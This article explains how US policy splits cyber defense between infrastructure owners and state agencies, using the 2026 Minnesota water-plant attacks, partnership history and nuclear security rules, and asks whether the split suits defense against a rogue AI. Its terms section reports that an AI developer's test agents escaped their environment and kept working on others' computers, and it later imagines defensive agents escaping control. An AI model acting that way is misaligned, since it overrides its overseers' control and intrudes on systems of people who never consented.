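# Division of defensive labor between private infrastructure owners and state agencies

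## What is being divided between infrastructure owners and the state?

In most market economies, the company or public body that runs a power grid, a water plant or a data center also has to protect it and repair it after an attack. The state reserves for itself the work of gathering intelligence on attackers, arresting them, and sometimes using force against them. US policy has built on this split since the late 1990s, and the split developed with human attackers in mind, whether criminals, terrorists or foreign armed services. AI systems can now break into computers with little human help, which raises the question of whether the same split would work against an AI that nobody controls. One view is that it would work fairly well, because owners may not need autonomous AI to do their share.

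### A water plant in Minnesota

On July 27, 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped working. According to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water while it drew on a backup tank. Within a couple of hours, workers had taken manual control of the pump and restored the flow. Braham's officials learned only afterwards, from state IT teams, that the failure was part of a coordinated cyberattack. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reported that hackers had disrupted controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities that week. A CSIS commentary, *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, put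 the total at no fewer than 12 states and 100 municipalities.

The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves, run pumps and dose chemicals. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a July 30 alert from the FBI and EPA, describes how the attackers reached controllers exposed to the open internet, then locked operators out by changing the controllers' network addresses and setting new passwords. Some utilities lost only the ability to monitor their equipment, while others lost control of it and reported falling pressure and flooding.

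Nearly all of the two agencies' advice to owners concerns the owners' own equipment. The agencies advise owners to take the controllers off the public internet, put a gateway and a firewall in front of them, and choose strong passwords. They also advise turning the key switch on each controller to the position that blocks changes to its program, and practising running the plant by hand. After an intrusion, operators should compare the running program with a known good copy, and check a backup for malicious code before restoring it. Patching, the usual remedy for office computers, is harder for this equipment. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify a fix, that the plant may have to go offline to receive it, and that sometimes no fix exists.

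A week after the attack, Braham's plant was still off the internet, so one of the city's two public works employees had to be inside the plant to change anything about the treatment. Mayor Nate George said that another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center reported. Disconnecting a plant takes little technical work, but it requires extra labor every day that the plant stays offline.

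None of this work deals with the attackers. Identifying them is intelligence work, which a city of 1,700 has no means of doing. Slowik, an analyst of foreign hackers quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), blamed the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CSIS also thought Iran was the likely culprit but noted that the US government had not confirmed it and that attribution often takes weeks or months. Reports also differed on whether anyone had claimed the attacks. McLaughlin wrote on August 12 that no well-known Iranian group had done so, while CSIS wrote that one such group, the CyberAv3ngers, had.

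An earlier water case better shows what the state can do once it has identified a suspect. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced two indictments against Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian national. Prosecutors accuse her of helping two pro-Russian hacking groups, and allege that Russian military intelligence founded, funded and directed one of them. That group attacked public drinking water systems in several states, damaging controls and spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons. US authorities had already secured Dubranova's extradition, and the Treasury had imposed sanctions on two other members in 2024. The State Department added a reward of up to $2 million for information on people associated with the group. Dubranova pleaded not guilty.

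The state can also go after an attacker's equipment. In *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations*, Maryland's intelligence-sharing center (MCAC) relayed news that the Justice Department had used a warrant to seize four internet domains. Iran's intelligence ministry had used them to claim credit for hacks, post stolen data, and call for the killing of journalists and dissidents. A water utility has no power to extradite, impose sanctions, or seize a domain.

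Besides pursuing attackers, the federal government gives infrastructure owners a good deal of help. The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names the parts of the federal response and assigns each a lead agency. The FBI leads "threat response", which covers investigation, attribution, and the pursuit and disruption of the attacker. Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, said in remarks carried by the trade publication MeriTalk that this meant investigating the crime "so that we can hunt down the bad actor". The Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response", which is technical assistance to the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The victim must also keep running, pay for the damage and deal with customers, and if the victim is a private entity, the federal government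 "typically will not play a role" in that effort.

The *Incident Response Guide* (2024), written for water utilities by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the EPA, keeps the same leads, with CISA now responsible for asset response. CISA may send people to a plant, examine its networks and advise on how to remove an intruder. An FBI team can be on site within 24 hours of activation anywhere in the continental United States. Government staff may therefore be present in the control room, but the guide explicitly does not mandate action, and the utility still follows its own response plan.

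Braham's plant belongs to the city, so the division there is between the plant's operator and the agencies that pursue attackers, rather than between private and public. A privately owned utility divides the work in much the same way. California Water Service, which SecurityWeek's *Cal Water Investigating Iranian Hackers’ Claims* ranks among the largest investor-owned water utilities in the country, came under attack in June 2026. Handala, a group widely believed to be a front for the Iranian government, published several gigabytes of data that it said it had stolen. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company worked with forensic investigators and with federal and state law enforcement. The security firm Mandiant found that the intrusion had reached only a small number of accounts on two outside vendors' platforms, according to a company statement in KALW's *Cal Water cyberattack confirmed*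 (2026). A large owner can call on expertise that Braham lacks, but it too leaves the pursuit of attackers to law enforcement.

### The terms

The usual US definition of critical infrastructure comes from a 2001 statute, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", that are so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on one or more of national security, the economy, and public health or safety. Assets qualify because of the harm their loss would cause, regardless of who owns them. This definition has proved hard to apply. By 2006 the Department of Homeland Security had a database of 77,069 assets, including petting zoos and water parks, while a later and stricter priority list held 1,404 in May 2021. Because the definition includes virtual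 systems, it can cover cloud services and data centers, and their operators count as owners too. These operators matter a great deal here because a rogue AI has to run on somebody's computers.

Hardening is work done before an attack to make a system harder to break into or damage, such as changing a controller's default password. Resilience is the ability to keep an essential service going during an attack and to restore it afterwards. Braham's hardening failed to keep the hackers out, but the tank and the hand-operated pump kept the water flowing. CSIS credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe harm across the affected states.

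Interdiction is finding, pursuing and stopping an attacker outside the defender's own systems, as in the seizure of the four Iranian domains. Whether a measure counts as interdiction depends on whose systems it acts on and has little to do with how aggressive it feels. A utility that blocks a hostile address at its own firewall is hardening, and one that removes an intruder from its own servers is recovering. Anyone who enters the intruder's server to delete the attack software is carrying out interdiction.

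A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. If an agent running a security test for its developer escapes the test environment, as OpenAI's test agents did in 2026, and continues working in other people's computers, it is rogue even if it is still pursuing its assigned task. An AI tool that a foreign intelligence service built and steers is not rogue, however much damage it does. The difference matters for the state's role because several of its instruments, such as extradition and the threat of prison, work only on people. Interdiction of a rogue AI would consist mostly of finding the machines it runs on and switching them off or disconnecting them.

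Agentic AI pursues goals through a series of actions it chooses itself, while non-agentic AI answers, predicts or checks, and leaves action to people or fixed rules. Suppose someone has altered the program on a pump controller. A non-agentic tool compares the program with the approved copy, flags the altered lines and estimates their effect on the pressure. An operator then decides whether to stop the pump. An agentic defender detects the same change, isolates the controller, reloads the approved program, tests the pump and then looks for the intruder elsewhere in the plant, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Both might use the same underlying model. A firewall that drops traffic from a listed address acts without a human, but it is not agentic because it follows a fixed rule.

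### The claim and its four premises

The view that the existing division suits defense against rogue AI rests on four premises.

1. Owners can harden and recover separately. Each can secure its own system and bring it back without joining in the pursuit of the attacker and without waiting for every other owner to do the same. Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association, a trade body, described the owner's position to McLaughlin by comparing hackers to a hurricane, which no utility can stop: "So we manage vulnerabilities and consequences".

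2. Owners can do this without agentic AI. Braham recovered with a tank and a manual control. The premise extends that to attackers much faster and more capable than the ones who hit Braham, and it allows owners any amount of non-agentic help, such as tools that find flaws or check backups.

3. Interdiction needs pursuit and coercion, and therefore agency. A pursuer has to choose each move in the light of what the target has just done, and has to act on property that belongs to someone else, often without consent. Against human hackers, detectives and prosecutors supply the agency. To get from there to agentic AI takes a further assumption, namely that a rogue AI copying itself from machine to machine would outrun human officers.

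4. Interdiction can be confined to a few accountable public bodies. They would act under warrants or statutes, answer to courts and legislatures, and be few enough for someone to supervise them.

If all four hold, only the state would need agentic defenders, and power companies, hospitals and waterworks could do without them. The most dangerous defensive systems would then be kept in a few places under named officials.

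The premises can fail independently, with different consequences. If owners cannot harden their systems separately, because they share suppliers and depend on one another's services, a careful owner would remain exposed through a careless one. The FBI and EPA warned of a similar problem in the water attacks, saying that where a third party had set up similar networks for many customers, one successful method could work on all of them. The state would then have reason to intervene more in private systems, by setting requirements or taking over part of the defense.

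The premise about agentic AI has the largest practical consequences. If people and fixed rules cannot keep up with an attack, every owner will be under pressure to run autonomous defenders, even those with only two employees. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. McLaughlin reports that a project with Vanderbilt University, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is training AI agents to defend water-sector control systems in real time. To shut out an attacker within seconds, an agent must be allowed to operate pumps and valves without waiting for approval. It could mistake a harmless fault for an attack, an attacker could take control of it, or it could escape its owner's control and become a rogue AI itself. Small utilities would probably buy such agents from a few vendors, so one defect could appear in thousands of plants on the same day.

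It would be less of a problem if the premise about pursuit failed. If someone could stop a rogue AI by revoking its access to rented computers, or by cutting power to a building under a pre-arranged plan, even the state might manage with people and fixed rules, and nobody would need agentic defenders. It would be a bigger problem if interdiction were necessary but the state could not be the only one doing it. Cloud providers, AI developers and security firms might hold the data and controls that a pursuit requires, and might be the only ones able to act in time. Private companies would then decide whose machines to enter or shut down, possibly using their own agents, and they would not automatically be subject to the warrants and courts that constrain the police.

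## What does the partnership model ask of owners and of government?

Under the partnership model, US presidents since 1998 have asked the owners of critical infrastructure to protect their own systems, and have offered information, advice and law enforcement in return. Owners decide how much risk to accept in their own plants and networks, while federal agencies look at the risk to the country as a whole. Congress has written parts of the model into statute, but much of it rests on presidential directives, which bind federal agencies but not owners, whose participation is voluntary.

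### From the 1998 directive to the 2024 memorandum

President Clinton set out the model in 1998 in Presidential Decision Directive 63. He gave federal agencies five years to eliminate any significant vulnerability in the country's critical infrastructure, including its computer systems. He also told them to avoid, as far as feasible, new regulation and unfunded mandates on companies. The two instructions were in tension because many of the vulnerabilities lay in systems that the agencies neither owned nor meant to regulate.

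The partnership produced little at first. In its December 2000 report, the Gilmore Commission, which Congress had created to study terrorism, called the new centers for sharing information between companies "still embryonic", according to the Congressional Research Service. The official in charge of coordination had no authority over programs or budgets. A single FBI unit was supposed to assess vulnerabilities, issue warnings and investigate attacks, but it had hardly begun. Today CISA does most of the assessing and warning, and the FBI still investigates attacks.

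After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and gave it a broad mission but few powers to regulate. The department published its first National Infrastructure Protection Plan in 2006 and revised it up to 2013. Early policy focused on protecting important sites from terrorists. Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005 that a failed levee could do as much harm as a bomb, and by 2013 the focus had shifted to keeping services running through any kind of disaster.

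According to FEMA's course page *Owners and Operators Critical Infrastructure Security-Related Activities*, owners may contribute by assessing risks to their facilities, identifying the other services they depend on, writing emergency plans with the authorities, preparing to keep essential functions going during an incident, taking part in exercises, and giving the government technical expertise. The government mainly contributes knowledge of the threat, which it is better placed to gather than any single company. According to the 2013 plan, officials could also persuade companies to invest beyond their commercial interest through "active engagement in partnership efforts".

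President Biden trusted persuasion less and asked Congress for minimum cybersecurity requirements in every sector. His National Security Memorandum 22 of April 2024 largely took the same approach. It confirmed CISA's director as national coordinator and required CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organizations whose failure could cause a chain of other failures across the country. Federal agencies were to use the list to decide where to send help and where to apply adequate risk management requirements. Owners on the list could therefore expect both more help and more demands from Washington. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025. A year later, the Congressional Research Service found that the policy documents meant to carry out his own approach had still not appeared.

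### The 85 percent figure

Speeches and reports often repeat that private companies own 85 percent of US critical infrastructure. The Bush administration used the number in its National Strategy for Homeland Security in July 2002, and the 9/11 Commission repeated it in 2004. Neither document explained where it came from. It cannot have come from a federal inventory, because the department that would compile one did not yet exist in July 2002.

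An inventory might not have settled the matter anyway. The department's asset database held 160 entries in 2003 and 77,069 three years later. San Francisco listed its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually. Any percentage depends on such choices, and on whether one counts sites, customers or money. Governments own or lease nearly 900,000 buildings and other structures in the government facilities sector alone. The Congressional Research Service gives no percentage and writes only that "much" of the infrastructure is private.

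The partnership model requires only that somebody other than the federal government operate the equipment for most essential services, which is a weaker claim than the 85 percent figure. Braham's city-owned water plant meets that condition, as does a private power company.

### Where an owner's duty stops

According to FEMA's page, private companies base their security spending on what they know about the risks and what is "economically justifiable and sustainable in a competitive marketplace". Beyond that point, owners may rely on government or on joint efforts with other owners. FEMA describes three such situations: the risk lies outside the owner's property, the threat exceeds the company's capability to protect itself, or protection would take unreasonable extra investment.

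In Braham, the rule is clear for the easiest and hardest tasks. The city is responsible for changing a default password, because that costs almost nothing. It may look to the government for help against a foreign military's hackers, because a city of 1,700 people could not fight them off alone. The rule is less clear about the extra employee for the offline plant, who would strain the city's budget. No federal official has the job of deciding whether that makes the cost unreasonable, and in practice the city, as owner, decides when it sets its budget.

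The government's responsibilities are just as vague. When a threat passes the limit, public and private partners are supposed to "collaborate" and provide timely warnings. FEMA names no agency that must step in and sets no amount of help that an owner can claim.

Such an arrangement can work while overwhelming threats are rare and strike a few owners at a time. The water attacks of July 2026 already reached at least 100 municipalities. If AI gave many more attackers the skill of a foreign intelligence service, or if a rogue AI had that skill, thousands of owners could face attacks in the same week that go beyond what they are obliged to handle, and all would turn to the same few federal teams.

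### Sector agencies, councils and sharing centers

Federal policy divides infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency called its sector risk management agency. The EPA leads for water, the Department of Energy for power, oil and gas, and the Treasury for finance. Homeland Security, acting through CISA, leads or shares the lead in ten sectors. One of these is information technology, which covers software developers and service providers and is the natural fit for cloud companies and AI developers. Some people want AI to have its own sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposed this in August, with CISA as lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services.

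Two councils serve each sector. Companies and trade associations form the sector coordinating council, which they organize and run themselves. Federal, state and local agencies form the government coordinating council. The two councils meet to compare threats, plan exercises and agree on advice to the government.

These meetings raise a legal difficulty because federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and keep records. A power company is unlikely to describe its weakest substation in a public meeting. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security therefore created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted the councils from the open-meeting rules in certain circumstances. This allowed competitors and officials to discuss weaknesses in private, though CIPAC itself issued no orders.

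Day-to-day warnings come through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which are member organizations that mostly serve a single sector. They collect reports from members, run operations centers, and send out alerts. Their national council listed 24 in July 2025. Because membership is voluntary, a center survives only if members find it useful. Food and agriculture companies formed one in 2002 and closed it in 2008 for lack of users, then relied on a special interest group inside the information technology center. In 2023 the group began calling itself a center again, though the information technology center still hosted it.

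Sector agencies have trouble telling what the partnership achieves. Their officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that participation is voluntary and that they have little or no dedicated money for their role. GAO reported in 2023 that only the EPA had procedures to track whether its efforts worked.

### Warnings out, reports in

The model centers on an exchange of information between government and owners. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is looking for a certain kind of controller, while the owner knows that somebody logged in to one at three in the morning. Each fact is more informative when combined with the other. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued for pooling such information by saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection" (quoted in Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident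 Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

CISA sends alerts and has offered owners free services such as scanning their networks for weaknesses. It also funds the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, the public catalog of known software flaws that defenders everywhere use. Sometimes the agency can see a vulnerable machine on the internet but cannot tell whose it is. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena the internet provider for the subscriber's name so it can warn the owner. It can use this power only to identify the owner, who then decides how to respond to the warning.

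Information moves less easily from companies to government, because a company that reports a break-in may invite lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from regulators. Congress has twice tried to lower these risks. A 2002 law protects information about weaknesses and incidents that companies give to Homeland Security in good faith. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with one another. This includes liability under antitrust law, which might otherwise make competitors wary of exchanging data. The act also directs the intelligence, homeland security, defense and justice departments to set up procedures for sharing threat information outside the federal government.

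That act had a ten-year term and expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November and has since extended it through temporary funding laws. The latest moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants Congress to first forbid federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That dispute concerns CISA's past work on disinformation and has little to do with threat data.

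The uncertainty seems to have done little damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-intelligence sharing group for companies, told Roll Call for *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Companies that already trust one another can apparently keep sharing for a while even when the law's future is in doubt. Thirty-five business groups are more worried. They argued in a letter to Congress that AI systems now find and exploit flaws so quickly that whether defenders keep up depends on how fast they share information. Daniel wants a medium-length renewal to give lawmakers time to add newer threats to the law's definitions, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies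 an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

After the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, Congress also passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the law as a move from voluntary to mandatory reporting. Covered owners will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

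These duties do not yet apply, because CISA has to define them in a rule first. Its 2024 proposal would cover owners above a certain size and others that meet sector-specific criteria. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other federal reporting rules. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the rule was still pending there on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, Mascellino notes, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

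Even in force, the rule would mostly give the government a record of past attacks rather than a live picture of current ones. A three-day reporting deadline is reasonable for a utility that is busy restoring service, and CISA can use the reports to connect incidents that looked separate. But three days is too long to warn the next victim of an attack that spreads within hours. Warnings that fast would still depend on owners choosing to call early. Separate, newer laws require AI developers to disclose incidents.

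### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On March 13, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC as part of a presidential order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. The companies' own councils could still meet, but their meetings with officials lost the promise of confidentiality. Several advisory boards ended at the same time, including the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that the decision drew a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators.

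Five days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which calls for state and local governments to take "a more active and significant role" in preparedness. The order also replaces planning for all hazards with a "risk-informed approach". It does not explain in detail how the two differ, and it assigns no specific tasks to states.

There is reason to doubt that the states are ready for their new responsibility, and they have lost some of the federal support they would need to carry it out. Some had earlier declined to send the federal government lists of their critical assets, and several of those said they lacked the expertise to determine what would happen if a complex system failed. Twelve days before the order, the administration canceled funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which sends cyber warnings to state and local governments. The cut took half of the center's operating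 budget for the rest of that fiscal year. By September 2025, state cybersecurity officials were telling reporters that help from CISA's regional offices had dwindled.

In the summer of 2026, more than 15 months after CIPAC closed, CISA set up a successor called ANCHOR-CI (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure). Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four kinds of council. The sector councils return, and cross-sector councils deal with risks that several sectors share. Industry councils serve businesses that fit no single sector, which might suit AI developers, and regional councils handle local threats. Press reports early in the year had suggested that the new body would allow for more open meetings and public records than CIPAC did. That would be good for accountability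 but might make owners less frank. The homeland security secretary may extend ANCHOR-CI's initial two-year term, but a secretary closed CIPAC by directive, so owners have little assurance that its successor will last.

Some companies are now organizing themselves instead of waiting for the federal government to do it. In *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, Geller (2026) reported in May on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group whose main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

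CISA, the agency at the center of the model, has lost about a third of its workforce to layoffs and departures since President Trump returned to office, McKay reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). The administration asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, and Congress settled on around $300 million. In late August 2026 the agency stopped offering six types of free cybersecurity assessment to infrastructure owners. It called the assessments redundant, though it was also short of staff and money.

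Small owners lose the most from such cuts. James A. Lewis, a veteran of US cyber policy, described to McKay the many local water utilities with perhaps 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". A large utility can hire a security firm to do an assessment that CISA no longer provides, but a small one will probably go without. CISA still takes in reports, publishes warnings and writes rules, so Lewis goes too far in believing that it no longer functions. Acting director Nick Andersen has also promised hundreds of new staff, and by September the agency was close to hiring them, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). However, the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would give CISA $386 million less than it had in 2025.

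In October 2026 CISA published a ten-page plan, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. Its three parts cover leading national cyber defense, protecting the most important infrastructure, and building the capacity to withstand attacks. In *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (2026), Starks judged that the plan largely reaffirms the roles CISA already has. The agency will start reviewing its services within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 days, and report on progress after a year.

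In the foreword, Andersen calls on defenders to "detect them quickly, evict them decisively, and keep critical operations running". Eviction here means removing intruders from infrastructure owners' own networks, so the plan stays on the protective side of the division of labor. The plan also relies on people the agency may not have. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* that CISA intends to equip advisers in its ten regional offices to support owners. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that the 2027 budget proposal would cut most or all of the field operations that still help owners.

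AI gets little space in CISA's strategic plan. In Pogorelec's summary, the plan gives CISA the lead in national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, "including superintelligence and quantum computing". Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, found only brief mentions of AI and much more attention to supplier security. CISA may also have a small part in the government's wider work on AI. It has been missing from public discussion of the White House task force on AI's cybersecurity risks. Experts told Geller for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that without CISA the group could stumble in its dealings with infrastructure operators. The sector councils, regional advisers and reporting system all run through CISA. If the task force learned of a dangerous AI system, it would need some way to reach 150,000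 water systems, and CISA and the EPA have the contacts.

### Who is responsible?

Two academic critiques suggest that the partnership model has more basic problems than funding. *Public–Private Partnerships Are No Silver Bullet*, by Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Manuel Suter (2009), argued that governments had borrowed the idea of partnership from a setting where it fits better. When a city hires a company to build a road, both want the road, and the contract states who does what. In infrastructure protection, the state wants security for the whole country, while the company wants only as much as its business requires. The state also cannot choose its partners, because it has to work with whoever owns the grid. The paper proposed that governments stop trying to supervise each company closely and instead help networks of companies regulate themselves, stepping in where the networks fail.

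In *Public–Private Partnerships in National Cyber-Security Strategies*, Madeline Carr (2016) found that governments and private infrastructure owners in the United States and the United Kingdom expected different things of each other. Governments treated private infrastructure as a matter of national security but were reluctant to claim authority over how companies secured their networks. The companies did not accept responsibility or liability for national security. By calling the arrangement a "partnership", both sides could avoid the question of who would be accountable for a failure.

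FEMA's account of the owner's duty supports Carr, because it describes where the owner's share may end but not who must take on the rest. A 2011 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that many owners believed the government would, or should, cover the wider costs to society if terrorists destroyed their facilities, although no law required it to. Since 2025 the federal government has also been shifting more of its own share to the states, so owners, states and the federal government can now each claim that the others are responsible.

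There is still a good case for voluntary cooperation. Owners know their equipment far better than officials do, and they speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. One of the main reasons companies take part is the chance to meet officials outside a regulatory setting. The OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, found in 2019 that owners may keep quiet about weaknesses if they expect disclosure to bring extra costs. A regulator with the power to punish owners for a flaw might therefore never hear about it.

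Some partnerships have also worked. CSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection* drew on 38 interviews with people in government, business and academia. Projects with a clear task and an end date, such as the financial sector's preparations for the Y2K date bug, did best. Standing partnerships struggled more because their goals were vaguer, though those in finance and information technology lasted. Senior leaders' support, a clear division of labor and early benefits for members helped. In 2025, support from industry and government partners helped save the catalog of software flaws when its contract was about to lapse.

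It is harder to show that cooperation can replace rules. A 2013 study found strong, active communities in fewer than half of the 16 sectors. In oil and gas, industry groups have been most active in voluntary security work in heavily regulated areas such as offshore exploration, while the less regulated onshore business seems to have produced nothing comparable. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipelines for years but preferred voluntary standards, and it issued binding orders only after the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021. Cooperation seems to work best alongside rules, or at least where owners expect that rules may come. Whether owners left to themselves would invest enough depends on economics as well as law.

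Under the partnership model, owners are already expected to protect themselves against rogue AI, and existing channels could carry a warning to them, but nothing guarantees that anyone will act on it. The table below lists the main tasks as of early December 2026. Statutes and directives assign most government tasks to a named agency, but in most sectors no general federal statute assigns the basic task of protecting a plant.

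| Task | Responsible party | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a facility and restore its service | Owner | Mostly voluntary under presidential policy; binding rules in some sectors, such as nuclear power and pipelines |
| Assess national risk and give owners technical help | CISA | CISA Act of 2018; National Security Memorandum 22 (under review) |
| Lead the partnership in each sector | Sector agency, such as the EPA for water | Defense authorization act for 2021 |
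| Advise the government on threats and weaknesses | Councils of owners and officials | ANCHOR-CI, under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act; initial two-year term |
| Prepare communities for disruption | State and local governments, with a larger role since 2025 | Executive Order 14239; no specific tasks assigned |
| Pass threat information to owners | Intelligence, homeland security, defense and justice departments | 2015 information-sharing act, due to expire December 11, 2026 |
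| Share signs of a threat with government or other companies | Owners, if they choose | Same act, which protects them from liability |
| Identify and warn the owners of exposed systems | CISA, using subpoenas to internet providers | Defense authorization act for 2021 |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Owners that the final rule covers | CIRCIA (2022); not yet in effect |
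| Investigate and pursue attackers | FBI as lead agency | Obama's 2016 directive on cyber incidents; criminal law |
| Order emergency measures on the power grid | Secretary of Energy, in a declared grid emergency | Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. 824o-1) |

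## How far may an owner go against an attacker?

The partnership model doesn't clearly define where an owner's duty ends, but US law on nuclear plants, drones and computers is more definite. Nuclear regulations specify how strong an attacker a private company must be able to defeat, while drone and computer laws limit what a company may do to an attacker, even when it has the skill to do more. Owners may guard their own sites, sometimes with rifles, but generally may not interfere with someone else's property, even a drone overhead or the server an attack is coming from.

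### Nuclear plants and the attacker that guards must defeat

A US nuclear power plant has its own armed guards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attackers they must be able to defeat, known as the design basis threat. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* publicly describes these attackers as well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and aware of which equipment to hit. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and "a cyber attack", which the section does not describe further. Restricted documents give details such as specific weapons, and the NRC can update them without rewriting the rule.

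The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the rule after September 11, bases this level on the largest attacker that a private force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Guards generally have only the weapons that civilians can buy. Congress let the NRC authorize better ones in 2005, but only the military and the police have the most powerful weapons, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to require a defense that depends on them. By law, the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, though most owners of other infrastructure may consider it when they plan their defenses.

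The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts owners from having to design nuclear plants to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule was adopted amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

The 1967 regulation depends on who the attacker is and the design basis threat on what the attacker can do, so a terrorist group could be too strong for the guards without being an enemy of the United States. Several commenters asked the NRC to define where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins, but it replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". If a force stronger than the design basis threat attacked, the NRC expected the guards to keep resisting, less and less effectively, while state and federal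 authorities brought whatever resources they had. Nuclear owners must therefore meet a firm minimum, but above it the division of responsibility is almost as vague as it is for a waterworks.

The NRC did limit the owner's role against attacks from the air, leaving active defense to the military and the federal aviation agencies. It refused a request, made in about 820 comments, to consider shielding reactors with steel beams and cables or a similar barrier. Owners had to prepare to limit the damage, for example by planning how to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after a large fire. The advocacy group Public Citizen, the state of New York and a local group challenged the omission of air attacks, but the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected the challenge (ELR, *Public Citizen v. NRC*, 2009). Courthouse News quoted the court's reasoning that "adequate protection" does not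 mean "absolute protection".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the owner's share of the defense with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at each plant every three years. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors walked the site, studied the guards' positions and played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A trained mock adversary force carried out the attacks, using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire and explosives, while a separate set of guards protected the real plant. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

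The guards' defense was effective in 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Real attackers might do better, because they would give no warning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that plants get advance notice of exercises for safety reasons and so that they can arrange two sets of guards. The exercises still reveal problems that written plans do not. For example, the Commission has used them to advise plants on how guards can avoid shooting one another.

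The NRC plans to scale back these tests after the 2026–2028 cycle by observing a single exercise that the owner conducts. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported that staff proposals would cut the annual inspection hours for these exercises from 287 to between 149 and 170. Although a real attack on a reactor would either succeed or fail, the staff also wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" on the grounds that they encourage a win-or-lose mentality.

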